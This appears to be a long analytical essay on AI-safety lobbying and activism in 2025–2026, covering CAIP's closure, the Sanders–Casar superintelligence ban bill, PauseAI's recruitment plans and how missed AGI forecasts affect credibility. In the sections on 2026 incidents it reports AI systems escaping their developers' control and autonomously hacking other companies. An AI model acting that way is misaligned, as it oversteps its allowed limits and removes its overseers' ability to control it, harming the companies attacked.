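CAIP closed in 2025 because it ran out of money, but people disagree about why the money ran out. Green-Lowe approached eight funders without success that year, and none of them gave him a specific criticism of CAIP's work. Some had heard from others that CAIP was not worth funding, and he concluded that its reputation had quietly collapsed.

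The former employee acknowledged that CAIP was partly to blame. It had lacked technical expertise, hired too quickly and put some people in jobs that didn't suit them. Its staff disagreed about the best way to pursue its mission, and two of the founding team left early. People who knew the funders said these failings mattered more than any general dislike of lobbying.

Funders also appear to demand more of lobbying groups than of researchers. A bad research project mostly wastes money, but a clumsy lobbyist might turn AI safety into a partisan issue or help pass a flawed law that lasts for decades. Some funders fear that a mediocre group will use up the little time congressional staff have for AI. The former employee thought the first worry was reasonable but the second exaggerated, because an aide who becomes interested in AI usually has more time for the next visitor.

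The third explanation is that funders prefer research because they know it better. The former employee estimated very roughly that less than 3 per cent of spending on AI safety goes to direct lobbying, and that the main funders employ four times as many academic researchers as experts in advocacy. American tax law makes the imbalance worse. Donors can't deduct gifts to a group with CAIP's tax status, and many foundations can't give to such a group at all.

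CAIP raised money easily in 2024, when funders presumably had the same high bar and preference for research, so these can't fully explain the collapse, and something must have changed in 2025. One possible cause is CAIP's reputation. Another is that some funders had stopped believing politics could make AI safer, as they told Green-Lowe. People who commented on his appeal suggested two more: hostile press coverage of the donors behind AI safety groups in Washington, and funders' own investments in AI companies. One commenter acknowledged, however, that Jaan Tallinn had helped fund CAIP despite being an early investor in Anthropic.

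None of these people blamed CAIP's forecasts, nor does anyone in other known accounts. The timing also counts against that explanation. CAIP published its most definite forecast in 2023, before its best year of fundraising, and was about two months from running out of money when it recommended *AI 2027*.

### Lobbying and incidents in 2026

ControlAI started briefing Congress in the middle of 2025, at about the time CAIP closed. It asked for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, a request that Green-Lowe had found ended meetings. ControlAI reports that it has since briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff, and has helped people send over 195,000 messages to their representatives. It doesn't say how many of those briefed were members, or how many agreed. The figures show that a group can now ask for a ban and still get meetings. PauseAI US's volunteers were also getting meetings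 with lawmakers.

By the spring of 2026, some members of Congress were raising the risk of extinction themselves. Anthropic had just announced a model called Mythos but restricted it to selected customers because it seemed able to break into banks and government agencies. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a House subcommittee discussion on 16 April at which members of both parties brought up the announcement. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the invited experts whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, didn't think AI would kill everyone, but he wanted the government to pay for serious safety research.

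After a series of security incidents over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all acknowledged that their AI systems had escaped their control and hacked into other companies. Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about one of these attacks (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). On 9 September OpenAI emailed congressional offices to urge members to pass safety legislation, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national requirements.

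Sixteen months earlier, Green-Lowe had written that any legally binding requirement on American AGI developers was at the very edge of what Congress would consider. Now OpenAI, the largest of those developers, was asking for some binding requirements. OpenAI may have wanted much weaker requirements than CAIP did, but the change is too big and sudden for a few small lobbying groups to have caused it. The incidents are a more likely cause, though the groups may have helped lawmakers understand them.

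### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI.

Stan (2026) writes in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* that the pause would cover systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more computing operations. It would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed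 by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Developers can estimate the number of operations before they start training, so officials could enforce the pause more easily than the ban. The length of the pause is much less certain, because a president could prolong it by leaving posts in the department empty or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules.

The ban would cover superintelligence and systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would have to seek international agreements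 and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere.

Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human performance, while press reports of the final text describe AI that exceeds it. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, the summary's wording might ban a product already on sale. Lawmakers would then have to define in law what counts as AI that matches people, which forecasters have argued about for years.

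Sanders and Casar justified the bill without a forecast. In the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders cited the hacking incidents and company heads who admit that they don't fully understand their technology. He and Casar also listed promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their systems became too dangerous, and accused all three of failing to act on them. When Casar discussed the speed of AI progress, he referred only to the past, saying it had taken four years to get from the first ChatGPT to "models so powerful they cannot be properly controlled".

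Several AI company employees endorsed the bill. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that on the present path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Scholz was not speaking for his employer, and a few employees' endorsements can't show what most of their colleagues think. Neither man gave a date in the quoted remarks.

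The bill had little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump had told the United Nations that week that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. ITIF (2026), the think tank Atkinson founded, called a ban "a profound mistake" that would delay medical breakthroughs and keep costs high for families. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants limits on the technology, preferred "a more measured approach", though it praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously. Two other House members had already proposed a far milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Common Dreams describes as a set of voluntary standards for deploying AI agents safely.

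### Dates, incidents and insiders

Lawmakers sometimes cite dates. TIME quotes Blumenthal telling his Senate subcommittee in 2024 that AGI was no longer 10 or 20 years off, because "one to three years has been the latest prediction". Sanders's March 2026 bill to halt the building of AI data centres also used a dated forecast. *Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the bill, lists among the bill's findings Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Politicians can use a forecast about jobs more easily than one about AGI because voters know what an entry-level job is.

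Sanders's office relied heavily on insiders to argue for the same bill. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, it cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused, and Amodei, who favoured trying to slow down on similar terms. An American law could not meet these conditions by itself.

By September, incidents had become the main argument. They are easier for legislators to use, because a committee can question a company about an attack that has happened without having to defend a prediction. In their public statements that month, Sanders, Casar and Hawley talked mostly about what AI systems had already done.

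Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is the main exception. According to LaCasse, anonymous sources told the news outlet Semafor that it was the main reason Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. The senators may have been responding to his end-of-the-decade date, his background at Anthropic or the enormous attention he received. His post can't have prompted the Sanders and Casar bill, which they had announced several days earlier.

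Campaigners can also cite AI insiders' warnings without giving a date. *Congress*, a petition supporting the ban from the environmental group Food & Water Watch, cites top AI scientists who see a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. It gives no time frame, although Evan Hubinger's similar and widely quoted estimate was for the next decade.

### After the midterms

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from the Republicans, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). The next morning, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the Democrats might finish with 56 senators and 261 representatives, and that their win made strong AI legislation much more likely.

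He didn't think AI had decided many votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. More than 30 measures to restrict data centres passed, but some voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills rather than AI. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, draws a stronger conclusion from the election. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), she argues that voters backed limits on AI and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them.

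The vote counts are less encouraging for her. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats, with 56 senators, would need four Republicans even if they all agreed. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override him. Not all Democrats support a ban on superintelligence yet. Sanders and Casar will also have to reintroduce their legislation, because bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

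The Democrats will be able to summon witnesses and demand documents without the president's signature. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (WilmerHale, 2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, tells AI companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new year. Much of this scrutiny may have nothing to do with extinction. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' plans, which include inquiries into data centres, surveillance and the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with the government.

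The special committee that Foster and Ted Lieu want could give Congress a dedicated place to discuss the subject. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, was reportedly open to the idea in September. Other Democrats are the most likely obstacle, because those on committees that already oversee AI may not want to share the work.

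## Whether there is time to build a movement

Short timelines strengthen the case for acting, but they also leave less time for mass movements and treaties, which are slow. Somebody who is certain that AGI is six months away would almost certainly be too late to get a treaty, however strong the reason for one. The Congress that convenes in January 2027 will sit until January 2029. A campaigner who expects AGI in 2028 has no later Congress in which to seek votes, while one who expects it in 2045 can treat this Congress as the first of nine.

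### A million marchers

PauseAI UK has described two ways it might win. In the first, it has 10,000 highly dedicated volunteers who lobby on every question of AI policy, about 20 in each MP's constituency. (Britain has 650 constituencies, so 20 in each would take 13,000.) In the second, its protests keep doubling every seven months until a warning shot makes millions of people feel their lives are in danger. A million of them march in Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations for a global pause.

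If London's protests doubled every seven months, they would grow from the 300 people who marched in February 2026 to a million at the end of 2032, after about 11.7 doublings. A commenter on PauseAI UK's plan compared this growth with a forecast from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and took the forecast to mean that AI would outdo top human experts by February 2029. By then, the protests would have grown to about 10,000 people, a hundredth of the target.

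About 1,000 people joined the November march, more than the 720 or so this trend predicted. Restarting the projection from 1,000 brings the date of a million-person protest forward only to autumn 2032. If protests instead kept growing as fast as they did between the two marches, they would reach a million between mid-2029 and early 2034, depending on which count of the February crowd one uses. Two marches are a very weak basis for such a long projection, and Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, has said he didn't mean people to take the seven-month figure seriously as a specific number.

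PauseAI UK's second scenario therefore depends mostly on the warning shot. The commenter roughly estimated a 50 per cent chance that the protests keep doubling, a 10 per cent chance that a suitable warning shot occurs, and a 10 per cent chance that the government responds as hoped, which multiply to 0.5 per cent. Miller replied that the last two are far from independent, because a government is much more likely to respond after a disaster. He put the chance of a warning shot at 30 per cent and called the chance of a response after one "fairly high", but gave no number. If the chance of a response were 50 per cent, and the commenter were right about the protests, the scenario's chance would be 7.5 per cent.

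The commenter also wanted to allow for the chance that a million people would have marched without PauseAI, and for Britain's limited influence over a treaty. Even a march of that size can fail. In February 2003 roughly a million people marched in London against the invasion of Iraq, and Britain joined the invasion the following month.

Miller was more hopeful about the first scenario. He put the chance of reaching 10,000 dedicated volunteers before AI transforms society at about 20 per cent with PauseAI UK's existing staff and funding, and at about 50 per cent with ten staff. To get these odds, he relaxed the definition of "dedicated" to five hours a month, including time at protests. In early 2026, PauseAI UK had perhaps 100 people who reliably turned up. If that number doubled every seven months, it would take almost four years to reach 10,000.

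But he preferred to measure the time left by AI's progress rather than in years, because he expects PauseAI UK to grow as AI becomes more capable. If he is right, short timelines are much less of a problem for recruitment, because the movement would be about the same size when AI reached a given level, whether that happened in 2028 or 2045. Still, people take time to notice what AI can do, and a delay of a year matters far more if there are only two years left. Better AI also doesn't much shorten the time it takes for a new volunteer to learn to run a local group, or for two rival governments to agree on inspections.

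### Preparing for a surge

PauseAI's international leaders don't rely on steady growth either. Da Rui and Fournes expect the decisive growth to come in what Mark and Paul Engler, in their 2016 book *This Is an Uprising*, call a "moment of the whirlwind". A triggering event brings in far more people than a movement normally has, and for a short time governments may do things that had seemed politically impossible. Da Rui and Fournes list five conditions for a pause:

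- visible public support, so that leaders gain by signing a treaty
- enough agreement among experts and other influential people
- political will in several major powers
- a worked-out plan for enforcing the treaty
- an organisation able to turn a triggering event into political action

They think PauseAI can mainly help with the first, third and last of these, and leave the others to experts and policy groups. The organisation has to exist before the event, because public attention may fade before anybody can build one. By mid-2026, PauseAI had made a first version of a system for responding quickly to events and had used it once, when Anthropic announced Mythos.

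Da Rui and Fournes aim to reach critical mass in two to three years by training organisers who then train others. Fournes is more than 80 per cent confident that with ten times the resources PauseAI could build "a large, aligned and effective movement in under two years". He doesn't say how many people would make it large or how to tell whether it was effective, so his prediction would be hard to disprove.

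The idea has some historical support. In Waging Nonviolence, the Englers trace the phrase to Chicago in the spring of 1961, when the community organiser Nicholas von Hoffman agreed to host some of the Freedom Riders, activists challenging racial segregation on buses in the American South. He expected hardly anyone to come, but the crowd filled a church gymnasium and spilled down the street. His organisation then used the excitement to run a historic voter registration drive. In 2006, after the House of Representatives had passed a harsh immigration bill, 100,000 people demonstrated in Chicago and more than half a million marched in Los Angeles. A movement that can surge like this doesn't need to grow through 11.7 doublings.

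The same history shows how unreliable triggers are. A few years before the Freedom Rides, local leaders in Chicago called a rally after a lynching in Mississippi, and von Hoffman recalled being the only person there. The Englers acknowledge that many shocking events fade with little public reaction, and that a surge usually needs several triggers reinforcing one another. An organisation could wait a long time for the right combination, a serious drawback if AGI may be two years away.

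The Englers' remedy is for movements to create their own triggers. The Freedom Riders' organisers set out to cause a crisis, expecting violent racists to attack the buses and force the federal government to respond. Dutch climate activists repeatedly blocked a motorway in The Hague in 2023, and attendance jumped after police raided activists' homes and later used water cannon on the protesters. PauseAI has largely given up this method. It forbids lawbreaking, and da Rui and Fournes want its protests to look mainstream and to show politicians how many people care. They have good reasons, since they fear that any association with violence could destroy PauseAI's legitimacy. But PauseAI therefore depends mostly on others, such as whistleblowers and careless AI companies, to provide the triggers.

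The studies of recruitment that da Rui and Fournes cite also seem to conflict with the Englers' claim that most newcomers in a surge have no previous link to any organisation. The sociologists David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson found in 1980 that people mostly join movements through someone they already know. Damon Centola's work on how behaviour spreads suggests that people take a risky public stand only after repeated contact with several others they trust. Both accounts can be true if news brings in people who will sign something and friends later turn some of them into activists. In that case a surge speeds up only the signing, and turning signers into activists still takes time.

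A movement also probably doesn't need a million marchers. *Using momentum to build a stronger movement* (2016), Waging Nonviolence's review of the Englers' book, criticises campaigners' "numbers obsession" and gives the example of Alice Paul, who left the mass marches of the main American women's suffrage organisation to run a smaller, more dramatic campaign, and won. A smaller movement would be much easier to build in time, but PauseAI mostly avoids such dramatic tactics.

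A note on the book from the Oslo peace research institute PRIO praises the Englers for showing how patient organising and sudden mass protest complement each other. That supports PauseAI's plan to do both. But the Englers draw mainly on well-remembered uprisings, and organisations that prepared for a trigger that never came leave much less of a record, so the book's cases show that preparation can work but not how often it does.

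### What happened in September

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was the first good test of the theory. Miller told Foot that PauseAI UK had grown "pretty steadily" for three years, and that everything then changed within a week. As the Englers would predict, several triggers reinforced one another. AI agents had been hacking companies. The Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Coxon's warning became "vastly more explosive" when his colleague Evan Hubinger publicly backed it. PauseAI UK was protesting outside Downing Street about a week after Coxon's post, which would have been very hard without an existing organization.

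But it was too small to make full use of the opportunity. If at least 20,000 people signed up, that was about 200 for each of the roughly 100 people it could rely on in the spring. Da Rui and Fournes had warned in the summer that newcomers were already arriving faster than PauseAI as a whole could take them in. The big march came more than ten weeks after Coxon's post, when some of the excitement had presumably worn off. Turnout was fewer than 300 people above what the seven-month trend would have predicted without any surge.

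PauseAI can reasonably say that a larger organisation would have marched sooner and kept more of the new supporters. A sceptic could reply that even a widely publicised resignation brings far fewer people onto the streets than a law that threatens to deport their relatives. A bigger disaster might produce a bigger march, but nobody can control when a disaster happens, and it might come too late.

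### A pause without a movement

Someone who expects AGI very soon might decide to skip building a movement and try to persuade the few people who could order a pause. A commenter on da Rui and Fournes's post cited the American administration's ban on the Anthropic model Fable as a precedent, because it came without visible public pressure. Da Rui and Fournes themselves mention that countries reached a moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind it.

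Fournes conceded that governments sometimes act without public pressure, but he thinks they are unlikely to agree to a lasting international pause without it, because companies and governments have such strong reasons to continue. He also pointed out that if a leader can order a pause overnight without a constituency, another leader can reverse it just as fast. That is a good objection to relying on such an order for thirty years, but a weaker one over two or three, when a temporary order might give a movement and a treaty the time they need.

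Governments can agree on a treaty quickly if they have prepared for it. In the summer of 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most nuclear tests after less than two weeks of talks. They had been discussing a ban for years, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them the previous autumn. PauseAI is a long way from that kind of preparation in the countries that matter most. It has no organised presence in Asia, and a separate organisation, PauseAI US, campaigns in America. One potential donor guessed, admittedly without evidence, that a treaty was three times as likely to succeed if American rather than Australian policymakers started it.

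### Talking less about timelines

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, thinks campaigners focus too much on how much time is left. In a post written after *AI 2027* came out, she argued that people had known for at least two years that the risk of an AI catastrophe was too high and too close, and that they should now be working on solutions. She thinks most new forecasts should not change what a campaigner does, and that a strategy is fragile if it has to change whenever a new model appears.

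She suspects that people enjoy discussing timelines because it feels like a game with a right answer. What the forecasts predict is also unclear. They used to be about AGI, which she thinks has more or less arrived, and hardly anyone frames them around the remaining opportunities to intervene. Forecasts frighten newcomers without helping them decide what to do. Campaigners who use them to persuade people create panic and encourage listeners to quibble with the date instead of facing the evidence of danger.

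Her most practical complaint is that people abandon good projects that would not peak until 2029 or so and spend months looking for quicker ones, which usually turn out to be worse. They assume work counts only if they finish it by the median forecast date for AGI. But a project can do a lot of good before it is complete, and there is a 50 per cent chance that AGI will arrive after the median date.

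Suppose a local group takes two years to build and then recruits 100 volunteers a year, while a quicker project starts after six months and recruits 30 a year. If AGI arrives in five years, the local group will have recruited 300 people and the quicker project 135. If it arrives in three, the local group will still have recruited more, 100 to 75. The quicker project does better only if AGI arrives within about two years and eight months. This supports Elmore's complaint, but it also shows where a forecast is useful. Someone choosing between these projects needs to know how likely AGI is before the middle of 2029, but not whether it will come in 2032 or 2040.

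Elmore wants campaigners to choose a demand that makes sense whether AGI is two years away or twenty. She thinks a pause qualifies because it doesn't depend on exactly how far AI has advanced since GPT-4. She still accepts that a careful forecast can help people plan their own work and reach outsiders.

A commenter agreed that people plan too much around a single median year, but thought Elmore underrated how much forecasts can persuade people. Most people, including many who will make important decisions, don't believe that very powerful AI could arrive within a decade. Well-grounded forecasts had already drawn the attention of people in government who would otherwise have been busy with other problems. A definite forecast might also help people who vaguely feel that AI is inevitable and nothing can be done. Published models also sometimes give later dates than those people mention at AI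 companies and San Francisco parties.

Elmore answered that there are several ways to influence powerful people, and that they will listen more readily once concern about AI is popular. The disagreement is partly about audience. An official deciding how quickly to hire inspectors needs some idea of when AGI might arrive and may welcome an argument about methods, while someone deciding whether to attend a first protest needs much less detail. Campaigners could follow Elmore's advice at a protest and still present a forecast to a ministry, as long as the two messages were consistent.

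### Whether a pause depends on the date

PauseAI's demand doesn't mention a date, but the benefits and drawbacks of a pause still depend on when AGI would otherwise arrive. Suppose researchers need 15 years to learn how to make AGI safe, and a pause wouldn't change that. If companies would otherwise build AGI in three years, it needs to be delayed by 12. A pause that started today and continued until the research was finished would last 15 years, three more than necessary. If companies would otherwise need 30 years, the researchers would finish 15 years before AGI arrived, and no pause would be needed.

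In the second case, people who would have benefited from better AI in the meantime lose out. They include patients whose treatments arrive late, workers who would have earned more with better tools, and AI companies' shareholders. Age matters too, because a 70-year-old in 2026 would give up any benefits of better AI for much of the rest of her life in return for protection from a danger expected when she is 100.

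These losses might be small if today's methods are about to stall, leaving AGI far off, because the next few models would not have been much better anyway. They would be largest if AI kept becoming more useful for decades without becoming much more dangerous.

Nobody knows either number in advance, so a government cannot wait until the right moment to pause. Da Rui and Fournes add that delay makes a pause harder, because governments are building AI into public services and defence and will become dependent on the companies that supply it. This is a reason to start early even if AGI is decades away. But a long pause becomes harder to enforce over time. PauseAI UK's plan relies on the small number of companies that make advanced chips, and as chips and algorithms improve, a model that takes a vast data centre to train in 2026 may take only a modest one in 2050.

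The difference between a permanent ban and a temporary pause is smaller than it sounds. A pause that lasts until AI is safe will never end if nobody can make AI safe, and PauseAI no longer calls its pause temporary. A legislature can also repeal a permanent ban at any time.

Who can end the restriction matters more. PauseAI UK wants an international agency to decide when developers may safely build more powerful systems. Any large enough group of countries could also veto the release of a superhuman AI, for example because they feared others would keep the benefits. The pause could therefore outlast the technical problem by many years. Under a permanent ban, people who thought they had solved the problem would have to persuade lawmakers to change the law.

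The two also differ in what they cover. A ban on superintelligence alone would impose very little burden for decades if superintelligence were decades away, because nobody would be close to building it. A pause on the most powerful general systems would impose some burden from its first day. So the ban looks less burdensome if AGI is far off, at least until researchers learn to build superintelligence safely. If AGI is near, the ban may have to restrict much the same work as the pause.

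Other demands depend much less on when AGI arrives. A commenter on da Rui and Fournes's post would accept, as a minimum, governments having the capacity to pause, and Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy took a similar position. Building that capacity costs far less than a pause, and the capacity would still be useful if AGI took thirty years. PauseAI UK has proposed that the AI Security Institute receive reports of cyberattacks that use AI in new ways, and has campaigned for a law on AI companies' liability for harm. Miller called the liability law the most useful one Britain could realistically pass in the short term. PauseAI UK still asks for a pause because neither measure would stop a company from building AGI in 2028.

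## What happens to credibility when a date passes

If 2028 ends without AGI, somebody who joined a campaign because she expected it by then may stop believing the people who recruited her. This is the credibility objection, one of the two main objections to campaigning on short timelines. It has four premises:

- people hear campaigners as giving dates, whatever the campaigners actually say
- some of those dates will pass without AGI or a disaster
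- audiences will then discount the whole warning, and not only the date
- they will do so just when the warning matters most

A researcher who shared the campaigners' fears made this argument in a 2023 note of caution about press coverage of AI risk. The researcher couldn't rule out dangerous AI within ten years but thought it was more likely to take 15 to 40. Journalists tended to leave out that kind of uncertainty, and colleagues outside the field were getting the impression that the danger was close.

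The researcher then imagined a 2028 in which AI has brought many benefits and some serious harms, but nothing close to extinction, and the alarm of 2023 looks silly. Politicians who staked their reputations on it don't want to do so again, although AI is only now becoming dangerous enough to need their attention. To avoid this, the researcher advised campaigners to say openly that dangerous AI might well be more than a decade away, and that work had to start anyway because it would take a long time. The researcher also advised them to stay on good terms with people who campaign against AI's present harms, who would probably look right in five years.

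The note compared this future with the fate of *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that used a computer model to warn that a growing world economy would eventually collapse. Critics later mocked the book for a prediction it had not made, that gold, oil and other materials would run out before 2000. Their figures came from a table showing how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing and nobody found any more. In the book's main scenario, the collapse comes in the twenty-first century.

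Several people responded to the note by arguing that AI would still be visibly advancing. One argued that even if the most dangerous systems were 20 or 30 years off, AI would be doing impressive things in 2033 and the public would expect more to come, so few people would think the campaigners of 2023 had raised a false alarm. The researcher called this a strong counter-argument. Another commenter disagreed, because visible progress also means useful products. People who benefit from AI every day, and have never suffered the harms they heard about, may conclude that it is safe and that campaigners nearly deprived them of it.

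Campaigners can also reply that they rarely gave dates. At the end of 2024 the journalist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem, because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". A writer sympathetic to the advocates then asked on social media for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had proved false, and received none that qualified. The search was weak, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them probably shared the writer's views. But the critics, who had every reason to cite such a prediction, hadn't done so either.

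The accusation of crying wolf persists partly because people hear a demand for regulation as a prediction of what will happen without it. Since the open letter of March 2023, companies have trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4 without causing human extinction. This doesn't refute anything in the letter, but a reader who took it to mean that the next model would be fatal will think it was wrong. Critics also sometimes make the accusation too early. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton expected AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, and some accused him of it long before the first five had passed.

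Computing thresholds, like dates, can embarrass campaigners. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy non-profit, put models trained with as few as 10²³ computing operations in a class that might threaten humanity's existence if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released a model above that threshold for anyone to download. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill of 2026 starts at 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times higher.

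### What a missed date should cost

How much trust a forecaster ought to lose depends on what she predicted. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, a sceptic gives it 1 per cent, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. Three years then pass without AGI. The chance of that was 0.9³, or 73 per cent, if the forecaster was right, and 0.99³, or 97 per cent, if the sceptic was. The listener should now think the forecaster has a 0.729 ÷ (0.729 + 0.970), or about 43 per cent, chance of being right, down from 50.

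If she had forecast a 90 per cent chance of AGI within the three years, she would have given only a 10 per cent chance of seeing none. Her share would then fall to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.970), or about 9 per cent. If she had forecast a 10 per cent chance each year, her share would take about 24 years without AGI to fall that far.

The listener's estimate of the danger changes even less. If he averages the cautious forecaster's view with the sceptic's, he initially puts the chance of AGI in the next year at 5.5 per cent. After three years without AGI, he puts the chance for the following year at 4.9 per cent. Almost any precaution that made sense at the start would still make sense.

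Many people hear "months away" but miss the small chance attached to it, and newspaper coverage has already shown how a date changes as people repeat it. The same thing has happened to the best-known chart of AI progress, on which the evaluator METR plots the length of tasks AI can complete. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), enthusiasts have used the chart to claim that AGI is close, and people worried about safety have used it as evidence that the apocalypse is near. METR measures neither, and its tasks cover only programming and AI research.

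Some dates will pass because a campaign succeeds, so we can't tell from a passed date alone whether the warning was false or people heeded it. If governments pause AI development in 2027, AGI won't arrive in 2028, and critics could say it was never going to. Something similar happened with the millennium bug. Programmers spent more than a decade fixing computers that stored the year as two digits, and when very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people decided the danger had been imaginary.

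### What missed forecasts do to trust

Psychologists have tested how people react when a forecast seems to fail, though not with forecasts of AGI. In *When unlikely outcomes occur* (2019), Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark told participants that an expert had called an event unlikely, and then that it had happened. The expert lost credibility, even though unlikely events do sometimes happen, and lost the least when the forecast had used a number instead of a word. A campaigner faces the opposite case, in which she warns of an unlikely event and it doesn't happen. But the result suggests that "a 15 per cent chance" would damage her credibility less than "it could be this year".

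In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked participants to decide whether to treat a town's roads against ice, using forecasts that included false alarms. People who got many false alarms trusted the forecasts less and made worse decisions, although small differences in the number of false alarms hardly mattered. Participants made better decisions, and followed the advice more often, when the forecast included the probability of freezing. But they could learn what a probability meant by checking one forecast after another, whereas AGI will arrive at most once.

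Research on real tornado warnings gives conflicting results. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people in parts of the United States where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation above average. Ten years later, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 people in the American south-east. They found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter, and that residents' guesses about the rate were unrelated to it.

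If people don't know how often their local forecasters are wrong about tornadoes, they are unlikely to be tracking what PauseAI said about AGI in 2024. They will probably learn that a prediction failed from somebody who wants them to know. The damage to credibility may depend less on the number of missed dates than on whether an opponent can find one good quotation of a failed prediction.

The closest comparison is with forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, which were also uncertain, politically contested and tied to restrictions. *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020), by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, reports five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down a projection's uncertainty could raise support at first, but if scientists later reversed the projection, that gain could shrink or trust in science could even fall. Emphasising the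 uncertainty also lowered trust in some cases. A campaigner who hedges may therefore lose some listeners immediately but keep others later. However, the experiments measured responses shortly after people read about a projection, not years later, and the forecasters were scientists rather than activists.

Climate campaigners have a much longer record of missed dates. *Apocalypse Now?* (David Rode and Paul Fischbeck, 2021) collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970 and found that the dates of 48 had already passed. The movement still grew enormously over those fifty years, so it evidently survived dozens of failed predictions, though nobody knows whether it would have grown faster without them.

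The most famous climate deadline came from a misreading. In 2018 the United Nations' climate panel reported that keeping warming to 1.5 degrees would require cutting global carbon dioxide emissions to about 45 per cent below 2010 levels by 2030. Headlines and campaigners turned this into "12 years" to prevent a catastrophe. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues, 2019) argues, without experimental evidence, that people could give up once such a deadline passed, or that it could push governments towards desperate measures such as dimming sunlight.

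The argument about climate deadlines applies only in part to AI. Every tenth of a degree of warming does more damage, so climate campaigners still have something to save after a deadline passes. If those who fear superintelligence are right, there may be a real point of no return, so a deadline suits that danger better than it suits climate change. But scientists can measure the temperature every year, while there is no agreed measure of how far away superintelligence is.

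PauseAI has already missed one deadline of this kind, the "matter of days" that Fournes gave people who work on AI safety in September 2026. At the end of November, the British prime minister was still asking for an international deal. Fournes was writing mainly for colleagues, so his mistake probably didn't hurt PauseAI's credibility with the public, but some of those colleagues may be slower to set aside other work next time.

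### PauseAI's claims of 2024

PauseAI's urgency page, from the spring of 2024, contains two claims about timing that are old enough to check and two thresholds that AI might since have crossed. The easiest to check is Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, which PauseAI repeated, of a 15 per cent chance of AGI in 2024. AGI didn't arrive that year. Someone who began the year thinking that Kokotajlo and a sceptic who said 1 per cent were equally likely to be right should have ended it giving Kokotajlo a 46 per cent chance instead of 50. PauseAI gave the probability along with the date, which probably limits the harm to its credibility.

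PauseAI also wrote that it was "entirely possible" that scaling up would bring dangerous capabilities in a year or two. A claim that something is possible can hardly be wrong, but it is fair to ask whether those capabilities had arrived when the two years ended in the spring of 2026. That April, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

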